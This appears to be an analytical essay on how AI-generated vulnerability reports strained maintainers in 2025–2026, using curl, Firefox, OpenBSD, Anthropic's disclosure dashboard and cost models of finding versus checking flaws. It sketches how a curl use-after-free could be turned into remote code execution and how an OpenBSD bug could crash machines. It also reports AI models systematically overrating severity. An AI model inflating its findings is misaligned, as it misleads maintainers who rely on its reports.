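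Ellis argues that queues built on this principle worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare, but break when senders can produce such reports in bulk. The example shows why. An hour costs only 100 dollars if the triager has nothing more urgent to do. If unread reports are waiting, an hour on the current report also delays the next one by an hour, and that hour would be worth 1,000 dollars if spent on the next report. A second hour on the current report is worth only 526 dollars, so the triager should move on after the first. After one hour on each report, he has confirmed only half of the real flaws he has looked at, and if new reports keep filling his day, he never returns to the rest.

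## What happened when AI made vulnerability reports cheap to produce?

By late 2026 curl's maintainers were close to that triager's position, with new reports arriving before they had dealt with the old ones. The project's recent history amounts to a natural experiment, because it allows a before-and-after comparison of a change that nobody arranged as a test. Report quality fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026, while the number of reports rose in both years.

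### The end of curl's bounty

curl began paying for reports through HackerOne in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which researchers received more than 100,000 dollars. In earlier years the team had confirmed over 15% of reports. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, even as reports arrived faster. By September 2025 three or four came in each week, Stenberg wrote at the time, and the total of almost 600 since 2019 works out at about two a week.

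Stenberg gave several reasons for the fall. Many reports were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model, and he suspected that AI had also misled many other reporters. Some reporters exaggerated whatever they found and argued at length for its importance, but rarely helped to fix it. He also wondered whether earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws.

curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026, which Stenberg hoped would remove the incentive to make things up. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, and the flow dropped sharply. But GitHub's reporting system lacked things the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports and to discuss a report without its sender. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

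### More reports, and better ones

By late April the confirmed rate had recovered to 15 or 16%, according to Stenberg, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. More of the unconfirmed reports also described real bugs. The recovered rate is based on few cases. At seven reports a week, about fifty would have arrived since the return to HackerOne, and the team would have confirmed seven or eight. At the 2025 confirmation rate, it would have confirmed two or three at most, so the increase is unlikely to be luck.

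*The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate in late May at more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports and working longer hours than ever before. He tried to keep up because the backlog would otherwise grow, and he found it hard to live with a list of possible security problems that nobody had examined.

Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August and would delay its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he ignored the one report that reached his private email address. The maintainers took time off, reviewed contributions that had been waiting and returned to neglected parts of the code. curl kept supporting its paying customers during the pause, but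 no company signed up for a support contract to get that help. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. He didn't know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he would have been surprised if they had.

Stenberg had expected a large number of reports in August, but in his weekly email of 23 August he described only a few. Many more came soon afterwards. On 5 September he wrote of an "extensive queue", most of it from AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities. A week later he had emptied the inbox and written advisories for thirteen confirmed flaws, but half a dozen new reports were waiting before the week was over. In October he set aside a Saturday to catch up. According to his email of 24 October, about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days that followed, and sorting them took most of his week. That week led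 to the decision to handle minor flaws in public.

Ten reports a day was the autumn's peak, not its average. A few senders can produce such peaks by themselves, as Anthropic did in November with 45 findings. On 5 December Stenberg wrote that Anthropic had sent 25 more, which the team would not look at until after the release due on 9 December.

The number of published flaws is a steadier measure. In late May the project guessed that it might publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg noted on 18 September that it had already published 45. The October release added a record 24, and 19 more were due in December. Those would bring the year's total to 88, about as many as the bounty produced in almost seven years.

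### One severe flaw among the minor ones

Nearly all of these flaws were minor. In May, Stenberg observed that curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the next one, found with the company's scanner, on 15 September 2026.

In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) explains how a malicious server could use a use-after-free flaw in curl to run code on the machine of someone who uploads a file. The server stalls the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to the memory that described it, which the application then frees. While cleaning up, curl sends the server a request that reveals memory addresses, and stores the server's answer in the freed memory. It then treats part of that answer as the address of code to run. The attack needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes, a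 particular pattern of memory use and a payload of around 23 bytes, so the curl team thought a crash much more likely and rated the flaw high instead of critical.

Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. They shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and published the fix on 14 October. This is only one case, but it fits the expectation that a good demonstration saves the checker time even when the flaw is complicated.

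It also shows the risk of letting reports wait. This one reached a team that had emptied its inbox only days before. In a queue several weeks long, read in order of arrival, it would have sat unread while users remained exposed. A team can reduce that risk by sorting reports by severity before checking them. Curl can do this, since Stenberg says the team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below high severity. But someone still has to look at every report, and the sender's own rating is little help, since Stenberg has hardly ever seen a researcher understate a problem.

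### Payment, platform or better models?

Within a few months, curl stopped paying bug bounties, moved its vulnerability reporting to GitHub and back, and began receiving reports from better AI models. Some explanations for what followed can be ruled out, but these changes came so close together that the rest are hard to tell apart.

Many flaws remained in 2025, but most of the people reporting that year were not finding them. If researchers had already used up the easy flaws, that would explain the low confirmed rate in 2025, but not the record number of confirmed flaws the year after.

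Payment can't explain the volume of reports. curl's policy still rules out any reward, yet the project received far more reports in 2026 than it ever did while it paid. Ending the bounty may well have driven away people who sent fabricated reports in the hope of money. The sharp drop in February fits that explanation, but it would also fit if those people hadn't found the new address. In March curl returned to its old address on HackerOne, still without paying, and the slop did not come back. The move to GitHub therefore can't explain its continued absence, which leaves the end of payment and better models as possible explanations.

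The best evidence that the models improved the reports comes from other projects. Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were also getting more and better reports. People from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. curl's decision to stop paying could not have improved the reports those projects received. The poll was informal and gives no numbers, so it shows that someone working on the kernel recognised the trend, but not how much the load on the kernel's security list had grown.

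The content of the reports supports the same conclusion. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI. They often contained good proofs of concept, which had once been a difficult part of a reporter's work and now took "just a prompt or two". Removing a bounty doesn't explain why proofs of concept became easier to produce.

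HackerOne supplied a better comparison group. During 2025, curl's report volume rose sharply, while other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase. Reporters to those projects could use the same AI tools, so payment and AI together were not enough to cause a flood in 2025. Something about curl must have attracted it. Stenberg did not know what, though curl's fame is an obvious guess.

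The comparison covers volume but not confirmed rates, and it ends before curl dropped its bounty. If confirmed rates at the paying projects had recovered as much as curl's in spring 2026, that would be good evidence that the models were responsible, whereas payment would look more important if only curl's had recovered. Even a longer comparison would have become hard to interpret, because the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that used to pay for curl's reports, stopped taking new submissions in 2026. SecurityWeek attributes this to an influx of AI-assisted research. InfoWorld reports that Node.js, one of the projects in the comparison, then stopped paying rewards too.

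Publicity may also have increased the number of reports. On 11 May Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found a single vulnerability in curl. AISLE (2026) says the post prompted a wave of research and reports that led to 18 published vulnerabilities in the June release, then the most for any curl release. But report volume had already doubled by April, so the post can explain only some of the later growth. AISLE also sells a competing product and had found six of the 18 vulnerabilities.

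The most likely explanation is that better models produced most of the new valid reports and that ending payments helped deter invalid ones. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Later figures won't settle the matter because the maintainers have since raised the standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so a falling confirmed rate in late 2026 could reflect stricter judgement rather than worse reports.

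### Why better reports meant more work

False reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. When people advise Stenberg to ignore the slop, as they often do, he answers that there is hardly any left. He calls the present challenge, many high-quality reports, "much harder".

Some reports are still wrong, even if "slop is gone." Stenberg says about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described "just a bug." If the team confirmed another 15% as vulnerabilities, roughly four in ten were neither. Some of those were probably duplicates of real findings, since AI has made duplicates more common. More than half of the reports did identify something wrong with curl, but a maintainer has to read them all to find out which ones.

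When a larger share of reports is valid, the checking cost per confirmed finding falls, but total review time can still rise if more reports arrive. Suppose again that a valid report takes eight hours to review and an invalid one takes one hour. With 3.5 reports a week and a confirmed rate of 5%, the team spends about five hours a week on review, or 27 hours for each vulnerability it confirms. With seven reports a week and a rate of 15%, each confirmed vulnerability takes about half as long, 14 hours, but weekly review time triples to just over 14 hours. If ten reports a day arrived with the same mix, review would take over 140 hours a week.

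In this example, the higher volume of reports doubles the work. The rest of the increase comes from higher quality, because valid reports take longer to review. The real increase was probably larger, since the example counts ordinary bugs as invalid reports, which take only an hour each.

A confirmed flaw also creates work that a false report doesn't, including writing the patch and the advisory. curl sells security updates for three older versions. Fixing those versions for the October release took 55 separate patches, Stenberg wrote that week. Most of this work is repair and publication rather than verification, but the same few people do both. Several times in the autumn, they stopped assessing new reports for some days to prepare a release.

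The maintainers also cannot refuse minor reports. If curl declined to list a genuine vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, the reporter could appeal and somebody else would assign it an entry. Stenberg also feels an obligation to users, and some of the maintainers have contracts with customers who pay for secure releases. Low-quality reports were a large part of curl's problem in 2025, but after most of them stopped, the project still had too few people who could judge the good ones.

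### How a backlog grows

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and receives 25 reports a week, with the same review times as before. If 5% of the reports are confirmed, reviewing all 25 takes about 34 hours, and the team keeps up. If the rate rises to 15% and nothing else changes, reviewing them takes 51 hours. The team can finish only 19 or 20, so the backlog grows by five or six reports every week. After half a year, more than 140 reports are waiting, and a new one has to wait over seven weeks.

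A team can fall behind even if it has enough time on average. Suppose somebody sends an extra batch of 45 reports, as Anthropic did to curl, and the batch has the same mix of valid and invalid reports as usual. The less time the ordinary reports leave free, the longer the team takes to catch up.

| Ordinary reports per week | Time needed to clear the extra 45 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks |
| 15 | 10 weeks |
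| 18 | 30 weeks |
| 19 | 88 weeks |
| 20 | never |

A team that looks fully and efficiently occupied at 19 reports a week would need well over a year to recover from one email. That estimate holds only if people never work overtime, rush or turn reports away. In practice they do all three, so reviewers are often exhausted or reviewing superficially before the queue gets long.

Closing for a month gives such a team only temporary relief. It could clear about 85 old reports in July, but if 25 a week arrived again from August, the backlog would be back at 85 within four months. Curl fared somewhat better because August was quiet. Some senders may have lost interest or turned to other projects. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that stayed open in July, and the reports they received had not really slowed down.

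A backlog can also lead to more reports. While a report waits for review, the flaw stays in the software, and other people with similar tools can find and report it again. Recognising each duplicate leaves the team less time to review the original.

### Other programmes that closed their doors

Reports also surged on commercial platforms at about the same time. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false or low-quality. In April the software company Nextcloud suspended its bounty and blamed a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, described three kinds of sender: amateurs trying out AI, experienced researchers misled by AI agents, and AI developers who had automated everything from scanning to submission.

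Google followed on 1 October, when its open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Google attributed the change to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a notice quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It still accepts reports about its software supply chain and will process everything it received before the freeze, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The programme paid between 100 and 31,337 dollars per report, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

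Google's complaint and Stenberg's statement that the slop is gone date from the same month, and they seem to contradict each other. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which could explain the difference. But the reports Google called "not valid" may also have included real bugs that were not vulnerabilities, like most of Anthropic's findings in curl. Some reports earlier in the year were plainly false. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says the company had warned in March about hallucinated bugs as well as trivial ones. Without a breakdown of the rejected reports, nobody outside Google can tell which kind predominated by October.

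Some organisations that pay for reports have also seen quality improve. HackerOne's chief executive told Computing that better AI-assisted submissions were increasing, and at Microsoft the share of reports with nothing to fix fell while the total grew. So paying for reports doesn't necessarily mean that most of them will be false. Volume grew in nearly all these accounts, but quality varied. The sample is skewed towards programmes that struggled, because those that cope have little reason to announce it.

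Apple kept accepting reports but set a new limit on how many one researcher may have open at a time, according to a Financial Times account relayed in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). Bynario, an Italian security startup, said it had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 potential macOS flaws within three weeks. One of them, in the screen-sharing feature, could reportedly give an attacker full control of a Mac, and the article puts its black-market value at 100,000 to 200,000 dollars. Apple's system blocked the report of this flaw because Bynario had reached its limit.

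The limit on open reports stopped the flaw before anyone at Apple could read it. It was not lost among the slop, contrary to what the headline implies, and no triager misjudged it. The account depends heavily on Bynario's own description of its findings, and the firm could presumably have sent its most serious one first. But a limit on open reports applies regardless of what the next report contains, and it most restricts whoever has the most findings, real or not.

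## How do the costs of finding and checking compare for each confirmed vulnerability?

Apple's limit on open reports rations the time Apple spends checking them, regardless of what they cost to produce. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* is the most detailed attempt to compare the costs of finding and checking. Alfredo Pesoli and Lorenzo Cavallaro of Bynario, the firm that ran into Apple's limit, wrote it in May 2026 with Herman Errico of the software company Vanta. The paper proposes a cost model and applies it to figures that Anthropic and Mozilla had published.

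### Five costs behind a fix

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for vulnerabilities into five parts.

- Generation is the cost of producing candidate reports. It covers every run of the AI model, including runs that find nothing, and the computers that build and test the software.
- Validation means reproducing each candidate and removing duplicates.
- Impact assessment establishes what an attacker could do with a real flaw.
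- Remediation produces a patch, tests and an explanation that a maintainer can review.
- Recipient triage is the maintainer's work of prioritising the flaw, reviewing the patch and releasing it.

Generation is the cost of finding a vulnerability. Validation and impact assessment are costs of checking it, and remediation is the cost of repairing it. Recipient triage includes both checking and repair, but the paper counts it only for accepted findings. If a maintainer spends an hour rejecting a report, that hour has to be counted as validation or it will be missing from the total.

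The cost of validation is the number of reports times the hours each one takes times the reviewer's hourly wage. The number of confirmed flaws is the number of reports times the confirmed rate. When we divide the cost by the confirmed flaws, the number of reports cancels out:

checking cost per confirmed finding = hours per report × hourly wage ÷ confirmed rate.

If the confirmed rate falls from 15% to 5%, roughly as it did at curl in 2025, reviewers have to read about 20 reports to confirm one flaw instead of about 7. At one hour per report and 100 dollars an hour, the review cost per confirmed flaw rises from 667 to 2,000 dollars. This assumes that all reports take equally long to review. If valid reports take longer than invalid ones, the cost rises less steeply.

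The share of reports that are valid doesn't affect the ratio of checking costs to discovery costs, as long as someone checks every report. Suppose a search costs 10,000 dollars and produces 100 reports, which cost 15,000 dollars to check. If 50 are valid, each confirmed flaw costs 200 dollars to find and 300 to check. If five are valid, each costs 2,000 to find and 3,000 to check. Checking costs 1.5 times as much as discovery either way. But a maintainer who pays only for checking pays ten times as much per confirmed flaw when five reports are valid as when 50 are.

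### The other 90 Firefox reports

In early 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks using its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, the model scanned nearly 6,000 files and the company sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. Mozilla received about five reports for each vulnerability it accepted.

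Neither company published the cost of the search or the hours spent on checking, so Pesoli and colleagues made assumptions about both. If each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, and an expert costs 100 to 250 dollars an hour, checking all 112 reports costs 5,600 to 56,000 dollars, or 255 to 2,545 dollars for each accepted vulnerability. They assumed that the search cost 5,000 to 20,000 dollars, or 227 to 909 dollars for each accepted vulnerability. They offer these numbers only as a rough guide. Across these ranges, checking costs between about a quarter of what the search cost and eleven times as much.

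Anthropic spent about 4,000 dollars trying to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits and succeeded twice, in a test environment without some of the browser's defences. It also said that finding a vulnerability was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting one. Each exploit cost about 2,000 dollars, so taken literally, this means about 200 dollars to find each vulnerability, slightly below the lowest estimate for checking. The remark is too imprecise to settle the matter, but it suggests that the assumed cost of the search was not too low.

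How much work the 112 reports made for Mozilla also depends on what the 90 unaccepted ones were. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, those 90 described other bugs, most of which Mozilla's engineers had already fixed. Several were assertion failures, which occur when a check built into a program shows that one of the program's assumptions is false. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives. They credit AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors while a program runs and so separates real errors from imagined ones.

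Mozilla's engineers therefore spent little or no time refuting false claims. Divided among all 112 real bugs, the assumed cost of checking is between 50 and 500 dollars each. The higher figures, which leave out 90 of those bugs, are right only if Mozilla had no use for the 90, but Mozilla had invited them. Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers validated it in turn, and by the time they submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. After a few more reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each item, which moved much of the checking to Mozilla.

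Mozilla could do this partly because its engineers spend little time assessing impact. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that they generally rate a flaw by its symptoms instead of building an exploit to see whether an attacker could use it. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free, for example, they assume that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. They probably rate some flaws too high, but they use the time saved to find and fix more.

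### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Anthropic published the cost of one search. Carlini and colleagues ran a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections.

OpenBSD did not check where a range of acknowledged data begins. An attacker could choose a starting number so far from the real data that the comparison overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the same number as both below one limit and above another. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. To find this attack, Mythos had to combine two mistakes, the first of which is usually harmless. A checker with the attack can send it to a test machine and see whether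 the machine crashes.

The run that found the flaw cost under 50 dollars, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this number makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Anyone who wanted to repeat the result would have to budget for the whole search. The search also produced "several dozen" more findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if this means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most 417 to 833 dollars, or roughly 8 to 17 times the price of the successful run.

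A typical run can also cost much less than the average. Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that one engineer at the security company spent about 41,718 dollars in June on 71 runs over the company's own code. The median run cost 47 dollars, but the mean was 588 because a few long searches of large services cost up to 9,000 each. Each further pass over the same code found half as many new flaws as the one before. If each pass costs 1,000 dollars and the first finds eight flaws, a new flaw costs 125 dollars on the first pass, 250 on the second and 500 on the third. The cost of checking one report stays the same, so a more thorough search makes discovery more expensive relative to checking.

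Hindsight can also make a search look easier than it was, because the flaw's location is now known. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested this with six bugs that Mythos was known or thought to have found. The researchers gave other models the right file and three attempts at each bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found one of the six, in one attempt. The models could only read the code, and a larger effort might have found more, but most of the search clearly remained even when they had the right file.

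At 150 dollars an hour, checking would cost as much as the OpenBSD search, 417 to 833 dollars, if it took about three to six hours. A report to curl took 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time in 2025, so the two costs were probably similar at the prices of spring 2026. If the search became ten times cheaper, the break-even time would fall to 17 to 33 minutes, and checking almost any report that an expert has to think about would cost more than the search.

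### Forty-five findings in curl

At the end of October 2026, curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software on its own machines. Stenberg explained in his weekly email of 14 November that the service looked useful because Anthropic had found curl's recent high-severity flaw.

In its email of 5 November, Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities low and one medium, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Before the team could judge any of them, Stenberg had to turn the archive into separate public issues, which took some scripting and a lot of manual work. He spread this over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues.

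The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and rated them all low severity, including the one that Anthropic had called medium. Of the other findings, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was the report whose patch would have created the flaw. The team therefore read nine reports for each confirmed vulnerability, but only 1.1 for each real problem, counting both vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. At an hour per report, that is nine hours per confirmed vulnerability and 66 minutes per real problem.

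The 11% confirmed rate is lower than curl's average for the year, partly because of the maintainers' stricter standard. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they call bugs vulnerabilities far too often. He also says AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. Cost per confirmed finding counts all findings equally, so it doesn't reflect the difference between these five flaws and the severe one Anthropic reported in September.

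On 18 November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed, and nobody had looked at the 23 ordinary bugs. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix himself. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Curl had paid nothing for the search, so he had only the work of checking and repair to weigh.

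### Who decides that a finding is valid?

Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check some of its findings before maintainers see them. The firms reproduce each problem, reassess its severity and write a report. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

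This percentage measures something different from curl's 11%. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers won't fix it because it falls outside their threat model. By that definition, 41 of the 45 curl findings (91%) were true positives. Outside validation therefore saves maintainers the work of reproducing a bug, but they still have to decide whether it is a vulnerability.

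The 94.2% may also be too high for the remaining candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic says it prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. If those are also the best documented, the others will contain more errors.

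Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubted the rate for another reason. Anthropic's public ledger of its findings then listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. But a withdrawal doesn't show that the finding was false, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the issue was already known or when it edits the details (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Duplicates still take work to check. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings because many duplicated its other findings, but it had already sent the duplicates to maintainers. Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

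The closer reviewers are to the software, the less often they agree with the model's severity ratings. In the April study by Carlini and colleagues, contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, a month later, reviewers had upheld the rating for only 62% of the 1,752 assessed findings that Mythos rated high or critical. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

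Claude and the contractors can miss context that makes a flaw less serious, as one of the downgrades in Help Net Security's account shows. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Someone who reads only the code can't easily know who holds such credentials in practice. Inflated ratings waste maintainers' time by putting minor reports at the top of the queue and by making someone work out why they don't belong there.

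### The backlog of fixes

Outside reviewers have not yet checked most of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities. On 22 May, the list had 23,019 candidates, of which they had reviewed 1,900. From then until 2 November, the list grew by about 91 candidates a day, and the reviewers checked about 27 a day. At that pace, they would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if no more were added.

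Fixes come even more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports Anthropic's count, as of May, of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to maintainers and 97 patched. By November, the company had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches, an increase of about three patches a day. Even if all 629 patches had fixed vulnerabilities disclosed by May, about 60% of those early disclosures would have remained unpatched more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower because Anthropic can miss unannounced fixes and some early reports were probably duplicates.

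Anthropic wrote in May that high- or critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also had 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it estimated to be high or critical and had not yet disclosed. Faster checking would not have helped the maintainers who had asked for a slower pace, because it would have moved flaws from Anthropic's queue into theirs.

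Large companies have backlogs too. In August 2026, ProPublica described a recording of a mid-May meeting at Microsoft. The company had early access to Mythos, and about 50 employees were using it to search the company's code. In April alone, they had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management system. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, turn to the important ones in August, and start on about 300 moderate ones after that. Most of the hundreds of critical or important bugs found with Mythos across several popular products were still unpatched.

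An engineering manager, Hans Andersen, told the meeting that many of the bugs were exploitable, so doubt about the findings was not the main cause of the delay. Microsoft patched more than 200 bugs in June, which was thought to be a record, and more than 600 in July. But former employees told ProPublica that the company regards security response as a cost and prefers to put its best engineers on new products. Microsoft says it has invested in more people and in AI tools for triage, but declined to say how many of the bugs it has patched since the meeting.

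Leaving moderate bugs until last also assumes that triagers can judge each bug by itself. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that an attacker can combine four minor flaws into a serious one. Checking for such combinations would take far more work than rating each flaw, because 300 bugs form 44,850 pairs and about 331 million groups of four. Most of these combinations make no sense as attacks, but somebody has to know the software well enough to rule them out.

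Mozilla's experience shows that an organisation can keep up if it assigns enough people. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos had found 271 of those 423 for the Firefox 150 release. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla built its own harness, the software that runs the model and tests its findings, and connected it to its existing bug-tracking systems. It therefore paid for the search, most of the checking and the repairs, and could adjust the search when the engineers who received the bugs complained.

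### Who pays, and which figures are missing

A company that searches its own code covers everything from one budget, but in open-source software the costs fall on different people. Anthropic pays for the search and for outside firms to check findings independently, but 3,225 of the 5,087 findings disclosed by November went straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Those maintainers have to validate the findings themselves. Nearly all maintainers also make the final judgement on severity and release the fix, often during unpaid evenings and weekends. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic has set aside 35 million dollars in credits to help open-source projects find and patch flaws. If the credits can be spent only on AI models, they will not pay for any maintainer's time.

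Pesoli and colleagues think whoever runs the search should also pay for validation and for preparing a patch, and should measure success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainer work. Nobody publishes that number, and none of the searches described here has enough published figures to calculate even the simpler ratio of checking costs to discovery costs.

| Search | Cost of the search | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Hours of checking |
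|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | not published | 112 | 22 | not published |
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen | not published | not published |
| Tenable's own code, June 2026 | $41,718 | not published | not published | not published |
| curl, November 2026 | not published | 45 | 5 | not published |

To settle the ratio, a team would have to report the full cost of one search, including failed runs and the engineers who built the harness, and all the hours people spent on its reports, including the rejected ones. Tenable comes closest to reporting the cost of the search. It says that senior experts' time, rather than computing, limits the work, but it doesn't say how many hours they spent. Anthropic presumably knows what it has paid for computing and what the six firms have charged for reviewing 6,376 findings. Publishing those two sums would show what it costs to find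 and validate a real bug across hundreds of projects. The maintainers' share would still be unknown, because hardly any of them record how long they spend on a report.

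## What does a working exploit prove, and what does reproducing one cost?

Researchers have closely measured one part of checking, reproduction, in which the checker makes the reported behaviour happen again on their own machine. Reproduction settles only the first of the four judgements in triage, whether the behaviour occurs. A reporter can help most with this judgement, by supplying a proof of concept.

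### Signals that a program has failed

To check a proof of concept, a triager installs a clean copy of the affected version on an isolated machine, runs the supplied input and watches for a signal chosen in advance. The copy has to be clean because old files, odd settings or modified code on the reporter's machine might be causing the behaviour. This kind of evidence takes the least work to check because the triager doesn't have to follow the reporter's reasoning or know which line of code is at fault.

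The usual signal is a crash report. Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around risky operations such as reading memory. Anthropic used one called AddressSanitizer on Firefox. When a check fails, the sanitizer stops the program and prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. Sanitizers recognise only some kinds of flaw, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs.

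Checkers need a different signal for flaws that don't crash anything. If a flaw is supposed to expose private data, the checker can plant a random secret where outsiders shouldn't be able to read it. A proof of concept couldn't return the secret by guessing. If a flaw is supposed to let people act without permission, the checker can compare the system before and after the run.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties. One flaw let users of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete other people's projects. The check for a working exploit is whether a particular project is still in the database after an unauthorised user has tried to delete it.

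Anyone can rerun such a check with little effort, but building it takes much longer. The BountyBench researchers had to install each system, fill its databases and turn the reporter's instructions, which often left out steps, into a script that worked every time. They put the work at up to tens of hours for each system or task. A vendor that already keeps test copies of its own software avoids much of this work.

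### 3,600 hours on 368 vulnerabilities

The main study of how well people reproduce flaws is *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (2018), by Mu, Cuevas and colleagues. Five experienced analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory flaws in Linux software that had been publicly reported over 17 years. Of these flaws, 291 had CVE entries. The analysts counted a flaw as reproduced if the program crashed.

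In the first stage, the researchers followed a fixed procedure so that the results would depend on the reports and not on their own hacking skills. When a report left something out, they used a default, such as a version of Linux from around the year of the report. They first tried to reproduce each flaw from a single website's report, with success rates ranging from 4.5% for SecurityTracker to 43.8% for OpenWall. When they combined everything they could find through the references, they reproduced 202 of the 368 flaws, or 54.9%.

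In the second stage, the five analysts could use any method. They debugged the software, repaired the proofs of concept and searched the web for hints, which raised the success rate to 95.9%. None of them could reproduce the remaining 15 flaws.

| Stage | Hours | Flaws reproduced | Hours per flaw reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the reports | 1,600 | 202 | 8 |
| Investigating the failures | 2,000 | 151 | 13 |
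| Both | 3,600 | 353 | 10 |

The first stage took longer than ordinary triage would, because the analysts tested most flaws several times with different sources. Mu and colleagues give an average of about five hours for all the tests on a flaw with a CVE entry. That figure covers several attempts and includes flaws that the analysts had not yet managed to reproduce, although later papers quote it as the time an expert needs to reproduce a known vulnerability.

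A triager who gave up after the first stage would have dismissed 166 reports, at least 151 of which (91%) described real flaws. These flaws were already public and mostly in the CVE catalogue, but an ordinary queue contains many false reports, so the share would be much lower there.

About 95% of reports lacked some installation details, but this most common omission didn't take the most time, since the defaults were usually good enough. Missing instructions for running the proof of concept did more harm. Of the 97 reports without them, 83 failed in the first stage. Another 43 had no proof of concept, which the procedure counted as an automatic failure.

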